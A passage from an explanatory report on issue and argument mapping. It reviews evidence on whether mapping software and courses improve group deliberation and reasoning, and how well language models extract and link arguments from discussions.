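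Compendium also has templates, which are ready-made sets of questions for familiar tasks. Before the year 2000, a company used one to assess the risk that computers would misread the date. Experts answered the questions on a shared map, and the program turned their answers into a diagram of data flows and a written specification. In a NASA project on mission planning, researchers linked Compendium maps to video of meetings held by a crew simulating work on Mars. Scientists on another team could click on an argument in the map and watch the discussion that led to it.

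Buckingham Shum and colleagues reported that by 2005 people had used Compendium on more than 100 projects over ten years and downloaded it more than 3,500 times. These figures measure interest in the program but don't show whether it helped. The developers ran two-day training courses and acknowledged that not everyone who attended went on to use the method at work. In their experience, beginners could map their own ideas within days, but most needed longer before they could map a meeting with confidence.

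Their advice about who can use Compendium matters more for disputes about values. Less experienced people can fill in a template when the problem is fairly well structured, but contentious and unstructured meetings may need an expert. A template for discussing assisted dying would have to list the right questions, and the panel would probably disagree about what they are. So the easier way to use Compendium is least suitable for the kind of problem Rittel had in mind. Compendium's last release came in 2014, and nobody actively maintains it now.

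### A beginner maps seven meetings

*Rearchitecting a Software Platform* (Kim, 2002) describes a beginner's experience of mapping. TeamSphere Interactive, a small online gaming company in San Francisco, had hired Eugene Eric Kim as a consultant to redesign its software. Before that, he had taken Conklin's two-day course and then mapped two small meetings. In a month at TeamSphere he mapped seven more, each with two to six people, including himself.

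A week before the first meeting, Kim asked the employees to email one another the issues they thought important, phrased as questions. The 99 questions they sent gave him an idea of what people would raise, so he could keep pace with them for the first hour of a 90-minute session. After that, he spent too much of his time moving old items aside to fit in new ones, because he had put everything on one map.

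He reorganised the map afterwards and added the questions the group had not reached, which brought it to 187 items. Soon after, he watched Conklin facilitate a meeting for a non-profit and learned to prepare a separate map for each topic. His final record had 524 items in 24 maps, an average of about 22 per map, and he rarely got lost in it.

Kim believed that mapping had improved the discussions. The map did not show who had suggested what, and he saw several people consider a colleague's idea more seriously than he thought they would have in an unmapped conversation. In another session he asked the chief executive to list the company's marketing challenges without proposing solutions. After ten minutes the chief executive complained that he couldn't, because the questions on the display kept drawing his attention. He returned repeatedly to the same few issues, which led to an insight that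 changed the direction of the project.

Kim was a user of the maps judging meetings he had run himself, and he had no similar meetings without a map to compare them with. He also counted the items on his maps, and very few were arguments, which he does not discuss. Of the 187 items in the reorganised first map, 96 were issues, 79 were ideas (IBIS positions) and only 12 were arguments. The questions he added later account for some of the imbalance, but the final maps are similar. On average, 19 of the 22 items in a map were issues or ideas, and the largest map had 42 ideas and two arguments.

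The record consisted mainly of questions and possible answers, with few reasons for choosing between them. That may have been what TeamSphere needed, because its staff used the maps as a checklist to make sure the new design met every requirement. Kim says the company's problems were large and complex but well understood, and therefore not wicked. The panel on assisted dying, which already knows its three options, would get little from a map with so few arguments.

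### Genetic engineering in New Zealand

One well-described case did concern contested values. By the early 2000s, many people in New Zealand thought the public dispute over genetic engineering was beyond reconciliation. In 2003 and 2004, the researchers Karen Cronin and Jackson brought together scientists and community activists with strongly opposed views, as part of a government programme of dialogue between scientists and the public. The paper *Issues Mapping* presents one of the methods they tried, also called issues mapping.

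The method structures a conversation around visual models of the dispute. It draws on theories of dialogue and on problem structuring methods, a family of workshop techniques for groups that see a problem differently, so its results bear on IBIS only indirectly. But its reasoning applies to any map of a dispute about technology. According to *Issues Mapping*, official efforts to communicate risk have usually assumed that scientists judge a technology by the facts and that the public judges it by values. This assumption sidelines the public by making its concerns seem a matter of feeling, and it leaves the scientists' own values unexamined. A scientist who calls a modified crop safe has already decided which harms to look for and how small a risk must be to be ignored.

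The participants and the researchers both evaluated the sessions and found that the method helped to break down stereotypes of scientists and environmental activists, increased mutual understanding and reduced conflict. It also helped the group find policy options that everyone could accept. That falls short of agreement about genetic engineering, but *Issues Mapping* also counts it as a success when people reach a shared understanding of how their views differ, which is close to meta-consensus.

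The result is encouraging, but it is hard to say what caused it. The people who judged the sessions had either taken part in them or run them. Participants had to be willing to engage with their opponents, and many people on both sides of a bitter dispute are not. The method also relies heavily on an expert facilitator, who stops a few people from dominating and keeps the group asking questions instead of trying to win. A good facilitator might have achieved much of the same result by bringing the two sides together without a diagram. To isolate the diagram's effect, researchers would have to run similar sessions with the same facilitator and no diagrams.

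### Maps that anyone can edit

Several websites have tried to include more people than a facilitated meeting can hold, by letting the participants build the map themselves.

In March 2008, Peter Baldwin, a former Australian minister for higher education, and David Price founded Debategraph, a public website where people jointly build maps of policy debates. The White House used it in 2009 during a public consultation on open government, and the British Foreign Office used it in 2010 for a map about nuclear weapons. *The Independent*, a British newspaper, used it for the conflict in the Middle East. In 2016, Rachele Meda and Tiziano Peccia analysed a Debategraph map on capital punishment and argued that the tool could be valuable for democratic deliberation.

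Debategraph has therefore dealt with contested values more directly than most earlier programs. But a list of well-known users shows only that institutions were willing to try it, not that anyone changed their mind, understood an opponent better or made a different decision. Meda and Peccia's article analyzes a map, and a map can be thorough and fair without affecting the people who argue about its subject.

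Mark Klein, a researcher at MIT, designed the Deliberatorium for large groups without a facilitator in the room. Contributors post issues, ideas and arguments, as in IBIS. Each post should make a single point, and its author should first check that nobody has already made it. Moderators review the posts and can correct a misplaced one or ask its author to fix it. In the best-known trial, about 220 students at the University of Naples spent three weeks discussing how Italy should use biofuels and contributed thousands of posts.

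The topic mixed technical questions, such as how much fuel a hectare of maize yields, with questions that depend partly on values, such as whether to grow fuel on land that could produce food. The trial showed that a few hundred people working remotely could build one large map together, as long as moderators kept it in order. To find out whether the map improved the discussion, researchers would also need to have a similar group discuss the same question in an ordinary online forum.

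Kialo, a debating website that opened to the public in 2017, uses pro-and-con trees. Readers can vote on how strongly each claim affects the one above it. Newcomers only have to decide whether each claim is a pro or a con, which probably helps explain why the site has attracted so many more contributors than IBIS programs did. Someone who starts a discussion can also list several rival theses, which partly makes up for the lack of positions in a pro-and-con tree. Many of Kialo's debates are about moral and political questions. As with Debategraph, the number of debates shows that people enjoy arguing in this form, but not that it helps groups make better decisions.

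The most detailed accounts of issue maps at work, from NCR and TeamSphere, are about software, and the documented Compendium projects are mostly about planning and design. Only the New Zealand sessions and the public debates on Debategraph and Kialo clearly involved contested values. The New Zealand sessions were judged by their own participants and organisers, and for the websites there is evidence of use but little about results. The usual claim that issue maps help with wicked problems therefore rests mainly on experience with difficult problems where everyone accepted the goal.

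### The objection to forced formality

The difficulties at NCR, at TeamSphere and on the websites all arose because ordinary talk has no types or links, so somebody has to add them. In the 1990s Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall made this a general criticism of software in *Formality Considered Harmful*, drawing on their experience of building interactive systems and working with the people who used them. They argued that many unexpected difficulties arise because users are unwilling or unable to make structure, content or procedures explicit. When a program requires them to, people reject the formal part or find a way around it.

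People often have good reasons for not wanting to contribute to an issue map. Someone with a half-formed worry may not want to stop and decide whether it is a position or an argument, especially if the wrong choice will put it in a part of the map that nobody reads. Sometimes the work also mainly benefits someone else, and Buckingham Shum and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin's warning that group software runs into trouble when this happens. An engineer with a deadline, for example, may leave the form blank because recording her reasons would mostly help a stranger who might have to change the design in five years.

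The more serious problem with values is that people may be unable to say what their objection is. Hannah may be sure that there is something wrong with a machine advising a dying person, but unable to say whether her objection is about dignity, safety or her religion. If a website requires her to choose a type and write one clear sentence before she can post, she may give up or pick the nearest respectable reason. She might write "The system could be wrong", which is easy to write and fits under a position. The discussion would then turn to error rates, which were never her concern.

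One reply to Shipman and Marshall is that the effort is worthwhile because people understand a subject better when they have to state their ideas within a structure. On this view, a program that removed all the effort would remove the benefit too. The experience of TeamSphere's chief executive gives this some support, since he found the discipline uncomfortable and it led him to an insight. But a consultant sat beside him, asking the questions and doing the typing, so his case does not show that people would impose the same discipline on themselves.

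The other reply is that a trained mapper can do the work. Kim argues this from his experience at TeamSphere, where he never had to explain IBIS to anyone because he identified the questions himself and the others followed the map. Buckingham Shum and colleagues use the same argument against Grudin's problem. If the facilitator maps the discussion during the meeting, the people in the room benefit straight away, because they can see that the group has heard them. Leaving a record for later readers then takes them little extra work.

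This is a convincing answer for small meetings. Much of Shipman and Marshall's objection is to making ordinary users do the formal work, and dialogue mapping removes that requirement. But it has two problems of its own. The first is that skilled mappers are scarce. A group can hire one for an important meeting, but a city that wanted to consult 5,000 residents in groups of twelve would need more than 400 sessions, and someone would then have to combine the maps.

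Large maps are a problem for readers as well as for mappers. Kim found his maps generally easier to read as a plain indented outline, which scrolled in only one direction, than as a diagram, although the diagram was better for finding a topic during a discussion. Splitting the record into 24 maps kept each one readable, but readers could see a connection between two topics only if Kim had placed the same item in both maps, which he did just twice. That may do no harm in a software project, but in a dispute about values, the same disagreement about autonomy might appear in half the maps without any reader recognizing it as the same one.

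The second drawback is that a mapper who spares people the work of classifying their ideas also makes those choices for them. Dialogue mapping guards against mistakes in its fourth step, when the facilitator asks the speaker whether the map is right. This works only if the speaker is present, reads the label and is willing to correct the facilitator in front of everyone. Piotr did so in the example, but a quieter person might have accepted the first label as close enough. On a website, the contributor may have logged off days before a moderator rewrites or moves the post, and so can't point out that the new version misses their meaning.

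## Whether argument mapping improves reasoning

Teachers have measured the effects of argument maps more carefully than facilitators have measured those of issue maps. Most of their studies follow students through a university critical thinking course and test them at the beginning and the end. The students usually improve a good deal, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the maps, because few of the studies compared students who learned with maps to similar students who learned without them.

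### The Melbourne courses

When the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people for evidence to support their opinions on controversial matters, more than half of the replies were not genuine evidence. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) builds on her work. It argues that people get better at reasoning as musicians get better at playing, through long practice on steadily harder exercises, with a coach to correct them.

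A 12-week course at the University of Melbourne was based on this idea. Students did almost all their exercises in a mapping program called Reason!Able. In one of the easiest, they mapped an internet post arguing that the United States had not declared war on al-Qaeda, because states declare war on other states and al-Qaeda isn't one.

In 2002 and 2003, 232 students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions, before and after the course. Their average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4, an effect size of 0.80 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 79th.

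The course had no control group, so the researchers had to estimate how much the students would have improved anyway. They put this at about 0.3, based on studies of other universities, which left a gain of 0.5 for the course. A later estimate of the ordinary gain was 0.12, which would leave almost 0.7. Neither estimate comes from Melbourne students who took the same test without taking the course.

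### Pooling the studies

The lower estimate comes from Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, a master's thesis that combined 119 results from 52 studies. She gave larger samples more weight and converted every result to a gain over one semester. Five of her seven categories bear on mapping:

| Type of course | Results | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
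|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking with a lot of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Critical thinking with mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, no mapping | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Philosophy without critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Other subjects without critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

Students in courses with mapping gained about twice as much as those in critical thinking courses without it, and the two intervals do not overlap. However, the top two rows are not independent, since her categories add up to 119 only if the seven results in the first row are also among the ten in the second.

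Eight years later, *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies, many unpublished, of mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. But to count as intensive, a course also needed plenty of homework and instructors skilled at mapping, so the higher figure may partly reflect more work and better teaching.

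Pooling the studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a weakness they share. They measured students before and after a course, and the courses also differed in their teachers, workload and intake. Van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had yet run the obvious experiment, which would randomly assign a large number of students to two versions of a course that differed only in whether they used maps. He supervised Álvarez Ortiz's thesis, and his team collected much of its data, so the two analyses are not independent.

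### Teachers, practice and feedback

Van Gelder had designed the Melbourne course and its software and given all the lectures, so his enthusiasm might have produced the gains. To test this, Charles Twardy, a sceptic from Monash University, took over the lectures. He was new to the method and inexperienced as a teacher, and he thought he taught the first half of the course badly. His class of about 135 still gained 0.72, according to his paper *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*. Van Gelder's enthusiasm is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although he still taught two of the nine tutorial groups and the students used his materials.

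A more serious possibility is that practice, rather than the maps, produced the gains. Students who spent more time using Reason!Able, as recorded by the software, tended to gain more. The correlation was about 0.3, so recorded time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in gains. Students also chose how much to practise, and the most motivated may have improved for other reasons.

Van Gelder, who invented the course, considers practice the most important part of the method. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), he complains that outsiders who test the method tend to leave out a crucial ingredient and then usually fail to match the Melbourne results. The complaint may be fair, but if practice matters this much, the diagrams may only be useful as something convenient to practise on.

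Twardy suspects that the maps matter more. He expects that a conventional class with the same hours and equally well-ordered exercises would improve less, because a reader of prose can overlook the structure of an argument. Someone drawing a map has to decide, for example, whether two claims form one reason or two, and even very bright students often get this wrong. He admits he could be wrong. To settle the question, researchers would need a comparison class that practised just as hard on written arguments.

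The effect of feedback is hard to separate from the effect of practice. Twardy's tutors had time to mark only two of the six or so problems in each homework set, and he thought weekly marking would have raised the gains further. *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (Butchart, Forster and colleagues, 2009) describes a program used at Monash to make up for the shortage of markers. The program showed a green tick or a red cross as soon as a student placed a claim on a map. The Monash students gained 0.45, well below the Melbourne figure, but they used the program for only about half an hour in each tutorial. Perhaps they needed more practice, or perhaps students learn less from a red cross than from a tutor who explains the mistake.

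### Who enrols, and what the test measures

People who choose a course in reasoning may already want to reason better and might have improved without the course. Álvarez Ortiz raises this problem about philosophy students, and it applies equally to students who sign up for mapping. A test before the course measures where they started, but not how quickly they would have improved on their own.

The test itself may also exaggerate the gains. The teachers were not simply drilling students in it, since its questions don't look like mapping exercises. A typical one, according to Twardy, states that Susan and Andrew both eat out when Mark is late for dinner, and asks what must follow. But Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, point out that the test's two versions share some unchanged or trivially changed questions and are not statistically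 equal in difficulty, as a fair comparison requires. In some earlier studies, students also took the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, which is more reliable, and their gains on it were only a third as large. If the same ratio held for the Melbourne course, its gain of 0.80 would fall below 0.3.

In her doctoral thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, Van der Brugge (2018) finds that most tests of critical thinking fall short of the usual standards for psychological tests. Even the reliable ones may largely measure intelligence or careful reading. She also reviews a Melbourne project from 2011 and 2012 that combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques in the hope of much larger gains, but had mixed results.

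### A comparison group at Princeton

Cullen and colleagues, including van der Brugge, designed a study to avoid several of these problems. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from real philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". The researchers compared them with 56 other first-year students, mainly those who had wanted a place in the seminar but didn't get one. Both groups took the LSAT's logical reasoning questions at the start and end of the semester.

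The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, compared with 0.5 more for the others, an effect size of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started slightly lower and so had more room to improve, but they were still about 1.5 questions ahead after the researchers adjusted for this.

The seminar also seemed to improve students' writing. Without knowing who had written each essay, a marker graded 15 by seminar students and 44 by students in a large lecture course with the same readings and topics. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, but the sample was small and the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48.

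This study is better evidence than the Melbourne figures because it has a comparison group, a sounder test and a piece of ordinary academic work, but it was not a randomised trial. The comparison students were volunteers, most of them paid $20, and may have put less effort into a second test unconnected with their studies. They also had no special training in analysing arguments, while the seminar students had at least ten hours of practice a week, three instructors for a class of 15, and detailed comments on their work. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the diagrams.

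A fairer comparison would give both groups the same teaching and change only the format. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, a controlled trial with 81 psychology students, comes close to this. It compares a mapping group with a control group and a third group that learned to write arguments as hierarchical outlines. Like a map, an outline shows which points fall under which others, but it has no boxes and lines. The diagram is a likely cause if mappers improve more than outliners, but the course could be the cause if they improve more than only the students with no training.

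*An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) used the weaker comparison, assigning 74 students either to an eight-week online mapping course or to no instruction. Van Gelder's pooled analysis includes both trials but uses only the students' gains, so it leaves out the comparison with outlining. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) extends the comparison with traditional methods to how well people understand and remember an argument. People who are deliberating also need to remember the reasons they are weighing.

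Later studies have tried mapping in other settings. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) reports that students on a writing course benefited from learning to draw argument diagrams, and that the benefit remained after controlling for several other possible causes. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli tested one group three times over four days with no comparison group, a weaker design than Princeton's.

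On this evidence, intensive courses built around mapping probably improve students' analysis of arguments. Van der Brugge concludes that maps probably work as a teaching aid, and Twardy's experience suggests how. From a map, he could see exactly where a student had gone wrong, which an essay might have hidden. If maps help in this way, the case for using them in a dispute is more complicated, because nobody there holds the correct answer.

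### From a student's skill to a group's dispute

A student who finds the one right answer to the question about Susan and Andrew has reasoned well. The assisted dying panel's reasoning can't be scored this way, because its members might analyse every argument correctly and still disagree about how much a patient's freedom should count against the risk of pressure.

Students also usually map the work of an absent author whose conclusion they need not care about. Twardy found that when students supplied a missing premise, they tended to make it too strong. In a text about mental bias, for example, they wrote that people see what they expect, when the author could only have meant that people interpret ambiguous evidence to suit their own position. A tutor can correct this mistake in class, but a dispute over values has no tutor, and a mapper who dislikes an opponent's conclusion has less reason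 to notice the mistake.

Training in argument mapping might make a dispute worse if people learn to find weak premises but look for them only in arguments they dislike. A test that marks each answer separately doesn't distinguish this habit from looking for weak premises in every argument. Training might also help, because someone who sees the structure of an opponent's argument may discover that they disagree with just one premise. The classroom trials don't show which outcome is more common.

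In twelve experiments reported in *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) asked people to reason about current social and political issues and scored the quality of their arguments. This resembles public debate more than a multiple-choice test does, but it still scores individuals. *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance* compares mapping with outlining and with no training, and follows up the students six months later. *Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* puts students into groups, but it examines their critical thinking rather than whether they came to understand one another.

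Designers of new tools nevertheless cite the classroom evidence in support of group mapping. In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI programs question participants about their drafts and combine the finished contributions into a shared map. They cite research showing that maps improve comprehension, and hope their design will eventually help large groups of citizens with wicked problems. They leave a thorough evaluation, including of learning and bias, to future work.

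### What a trial would need to do

One of two claims that need testing is that people who have learned to map arguments deliberate better afterwards. A university with too many applicants for a mapping course could test this by choosing among them by lottery. After the course, researchers would put those admitted into discussion groups with one another, do the same with those not admitted, and have every group discuss the same question about values without a map.

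The other claim is that a map helps a group while it talks. To test this, the researchers would randomly assign whole groups, because people in the same discussion influence one another. In the first condition, a facilitator would draw a map on a shared display and check each entry with the speaker. In the second, the facilitator would do the same with an ordinary outline. In the third, there would be a facilitator but no display. Each facilitator would work in all three conditions, with the same time limit and background material. A difference between the map and outline groups would then be due to the diagram rather than the facilitator's skill or the checking.

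The main measure should be whether participants understand the people they disagree with. After the discussion, each participant could write out an opponent's reasons, and the opponent could judge whether the account was fair without knowing who wrote it. Researchers would also record everyone's private views before and after the discussion, and ask each participant which considerations bear on the choice, to see whether the group had reached meta-consensus. Repeating the measurements some months later would show whether any effects lasted.

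Such a trial would be large but feasible. By the standard calculation, it would need about 64 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions. With three conditions and six people per group, that comes to about 1,150 participants.

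## How language models turn discussion into a map

Argument mining is the automatic detection of claims, reasons and their relations in text. Researchers used to train argument-mining programs on passages that people had marked up by hand. A language model can attempt the task from written instructions alone, so a group without a trained mapper can have a map of its discussion within minutes.

Large online consultations have the most to gain from automated mapping. In *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe how, when too many posts arrive, participants lose track of others' proposals and just add their own, and officials struggle to evaluate the result. Human moderators improve such discussions, but large platforms rarely have enough of them.

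### One comment, step by step

Suppose the company that consulted Ruth, Piotr and Hannah now asks the public whether an AI system should give its own view on assisted dying. A man called Gareth writes: "Mum asked it what it would do and it just gave her a list. She had a right to a straight answer. Mind you, who's responsible if it gets someone like her wrong?"

The program already has the panel's map, with its three positions (give a view, lay out the main views, decline), and has to place Gareth's text on it.

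The model first splits Gareth's comment into points. There are arguably three: what happened to his mother, her right to a straight answer, and the question about responsibility. A program could easily discard the first as background, but "a straight answer" is hard to interpret without it. Splitting can also lose the phrase "Mind you", which is the only sign that his third point weighs against his second.

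The program then labels each point as an issue, a position or an argument. The third sentence ends in a question mark, so the program may add a new issue to the map, "Who is responsible if an AI system misjudges a patient?" That would be right if Gareth wants an answer. But if he was asking rhetorically, to object to the system giving advice at all, the map would show an open question in place of his objection.

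The third step is to detect stance, meaning whether a point is for or against something. Gareth's second point favours a system that commits to a view and his third counts against one, so a program that gives the whole comment a single stance will be wrong about one of them. A program might also misread his annoyance with the chatbot as opposition to chatbots giving views, when he is annoyed because this one didn't.

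Next, the program attaches each point to a parent, the item on the map that the point answers, supports or disputes. Gareth's point, "She had a right to a straight answer", belongs under "Lay out the main views", because the chatbot gave his mother a list rather than declining to answer. But the point resembles "The patient has less to go on", an existing objection to declining, and a program that relied on the resemblance would file the two together. Piotr's position would then look less contested than it is.

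The fifth step is to merge duplicates. One common method converts each point into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then merges the points whose numbers are close. This might merge Gareth's point with Ruth's "Hiding a view would be dishonest", since both are about candour. But Ruth's point is about a duty not to deceive, while Gareth's is about what a patient is owed. If the system answered, "I do lean one way, but I won't tell you which", it would deceive nobody, but Gareth's mother would still not have her straight answer.

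Finally, the program shows Gareth its version and asks him to confirm it. Suppose the label is "Patients are entitled to the AI system's opinion". He may have meant that, or that his mother should have heard her options in plain words. The label is close enough that he may well click "yes" without thinking about the difference.

Errors accumulate from step to step. If each of the five steps before confirmation were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, only 59% of points would come through without a mistake (0.9⁵). In practice, the errors are related, because a badly split point is also harder to label and attach.

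### Labelling and linking

Researchers usually score argument mining with a measure called F1. It combines precision (P), the share of the program's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right answers that the program found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect program has an F1 score of 1. When there are several categories, researchers often average their F1 scores, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

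*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns raw text into an argument diagram. The pipeline lists the argument's components and uses a language model to identify the main conclusion. It then finds the components that support or attack that conclusion, and repeats this step for each of them until no components are left. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 80.6% of the links right. The figure for links excludes arguments where fewer than two of the pipeline's components matched the textbook's.

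The pipeline did much worse on longer and messier texts. On a standard collection of student essays, its F1 for links was only 0.004. The scoring was strict, since a component counted only if it exactly matched the human annotators' version, and a link can hardly be right if the components at its ends are wrong. When the researchers supplied the annotators' components, the score rose to 0.23 on the essays, and from 0.21 to 0.52 on abstracts of medical trials, which are shorter. Much of the problem was therefore in splitting the text into components, and some was in the scoring, but the pipeline still did poorly on the essays' links when given the correct components.

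Linking statements is harder than labelling them because, as *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) explains, a program has to reason about two statements at once and about their place in the wider discussion. Linking also leaves more room for error, since a new point on a map of 200 items has 200 possible parents but only three possible types in IBIS.

*Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks most clearly. It uses the brochures that the Swiss government sent citizens before 53 national votes, which give the arguments for and against each proposal. Twelve students, three for each of the country's four languages, labelled every segment as a claim, a premise or neither, and marked which statement it supported or attacked. The majority's answer counted as correct. The researchers tested two models. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, received only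 instructions. They trained SwissBERT, a more specialised model, on some of the brochures and tested it on the rest.

The table covers the segments that the students had counted as claims or premises. Its first and last columns follow from the study's counts.

| Model | Right label | Right link, where the label was right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 43% | 25% |
| SwissBERT | 86% | 49% | 42% |

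Training helped a great deal with labels but much less with links. The students, by contrast, did better on links than on labels, scoring 0.62 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The vagueness of the task therefore does not fully explain why the models did worse at linking.

GPT-5.4 also classified many segments as not part of any argument, but the students had classified about 60% of those as claims or premises. A mapping program that made the same mistake would leave those claims and premises off the map, and nobody looking at the map would see that anything was missing.

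Language models could do better than these figures, since stronger ones have come out and GPT-5.4 was given no worked examples. But the brochures were easier to map than comments like Gareth's, because they are edited prose, the government had already sorted them into a case for and a case against, and the researchers had cut the text into segments beforehand.

### Maps from transcripts, comments and posts

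Mapping programs for group discussions start from different material, which affects how much they have to invent.

Lucas Anastasiou and Anna De Liddo's program parses a meeting transcript and produces a simplified IBIS map. They have also applied the method to a discussion platform called BCause. The title of their 2024 paper calls it a "hybrid human-AI approach", so they intended people to work with the model. Transcripts are untidy, but they show who spoke after whom, which helps a program work out what a remark was answering.

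Aaditya Bhatia and Gita Sukthankar started from comments on Polis, an online platform where participants post short statements and vote on one another's. Participants don't reply to one another, so the comments don't form threads. Bhatia and colleagues report that a program sorted the comments by topic, grouped similar ones, had a language model write positions for the groups, and arranged the positions in an IBIS-style tree. Gareth's comment might end up under "AI systems should be direct with patients", a position that no participant had proposed. Bhatia and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this tree or for the BCause maps.

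Language models have also been tested on moderation, a task related to mapping. Polis's guidelines tell moderators to reject comments that are irrelevant, repeat an earlier point or contain several ideas. In *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs*, Bhatia and Sukthankar (2024) used Mixtral, an open model that is now several generations old, to make these decisions for five Polis discussions in Kentucky and New Zealand, and compared the results with the human moderators' decisions. Its best average F1 was 0.24, and more elaborate instructions did not improve it. The model rejected only about 6% of the comments that moderators had accepted, but it missed most of those they had removed.

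The model had particular trouble with duplicates because it judged each comment separately, and showing it all the others would have taken more memory than it had. This is less of a problem for newer models, which can read far more text at once. The authors still recommend using language models alongside human moderators, partly because other participants are unlikely to see a comment again once a program has wrongly rejected it.

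Mark Klein's group has worked on posts for the Deliberatorium, where moderators check that each post makes a single point. In *Moderating Large Scale Online Deliberative Processes with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Babatunde, Nnanna and Klein (2025) gave part of that work to ChatGPT-4o because paying enough people to do it would be too expensive. The model separated ideas that an author had bundled together and sorted them into solutions, metrics (ways to judge a solution) and barriers. The researchers concluded that it did both tasks successfully. The model had more difficulty with arguments. In the bachelor's thesis *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, Singh (2026) notes that worked examples improved the model's handling of answers but not of arguments.

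*CivicParse* uses the same three types and also labels points as pro or con. Its developers trained it on 840 curated examples from the Deliberatorium. It reached 88.5% accuracy, with 91.1% precision and 96.5% recall, and did much better than a model given the same instructions without that training. These are good results for extracting and labelling points, which are the program's only two stages. Neither stage attaches a point to a parent, so the 88.5% does not measure the accuracy of a finished map.

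The labels "solution", "metric" and "barrier" suit a group that shares a goal and wants to know how to reach it, but they fit a dispute over values less well. Hannah objects absolutely to machines advising on ending a life. If a program labelled her objection a barrier, it would become an obstacle for the others to get round. If the program labelled it a metric, it would be open to trade-offs, as in a QOC grid. The program could misrepresent her in these ways even if it applied the labels exactly as its developers intended.

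### Guided Sensemaking

Guided Sensemaking, a design by Bhatia and colleagues, involves contributors before adding anything they write to the shared map. Three AI agents, each a language-model program with its own job, handle each contribution one after another.

The Socratic Guide reads a draft and asks questions about gaps and unexamined assumptions. Writers can revise their text or ignore the questions, but they cannot chat with the Guide. The Reflector redraws the writer's personal map after each revision, so they can see how their argument develops. When the writer submits the text, the Curator adds it to the collective map, groups related arguments and merges near-duplicates, but keeps links to the original posts. The Guide might have asked Gareth what he meant by "a straight answer" while he was still there to explain. It questions one writer in private, a more limited role than prompting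 a whole group as it talks.

Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the design with a class discussing whether people work better editing a document together or taking turns. A student writes that collaborative documents "can be very confusing", especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns. The Guide asks whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or from the type of document. Meanwhile, the Reflector adds the claim "Collaborative editing is confusing" to the student's map and supports it with "Increased confusion due to information overload".

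Bhatia and colleagues present this as the system working normally, but the student never mentioned information overload. The Reflector added that reason, changed "can be" to "is", and dropped the remark about spreadsheets, the subject of the Guide's question. This does little harm here because the student sees the map and can correct it. If Gareth's first draft went through the same process, the map might base his mother's right to a straight answer on a principle he had never considered.

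Authors also have less control over the collective map. They have the final say on the wording of their posts and can look up where their contributions ended up, but the design includes no step for them to approve the Curator's merges. Guided Sensemaking is still a design and has not been evaluated empirically, so nobody knows how often its agents would make such mistakes or how often authors would notice.

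### When the claim is about a value

Readers can catch many factual errors on a map without consulting the person who made the point. If a box gives the wrong figure for how often chatbots misjudge a patient's condition, they can look up the right one. But only Gareth can say whether he believes that "Patients are entitled to the AI system's opinion".

Merging arguments is especially risky when they share wording. In the Swiss collection's brochure for a vote on same-sex marriage, both sides appeal to equality. Supporters argue that same-sex couples should have the same rights as other couples. Opponents reply that equality means treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently, and that marriage between a man and a woman rests partly on biological facts. A program that merged the two arguments under "The law should respect equality" would show the sides agreeing about equality, although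 they dispute what it means.

Both sides also appeal to a child's right to know its parentage. Merging their appeals into one principle would be more accurate here, because much of the disagreement is about consequences. Opponents object that the law would keep children conceived by sperm donation from knowing their biological father until they turn 18. Supporters answer that some couples already go abroad for treatment, and their children may never be able to find out who their father is. But opponents also claim that children have a right to be cared for by both biological parents, which supporters do not accept. A careful mapper would keep "equality" as two principles, and record the child's right to know as shared and the right to both parents' care as disputed. A program could not easily make these distinctions from the wording alone.

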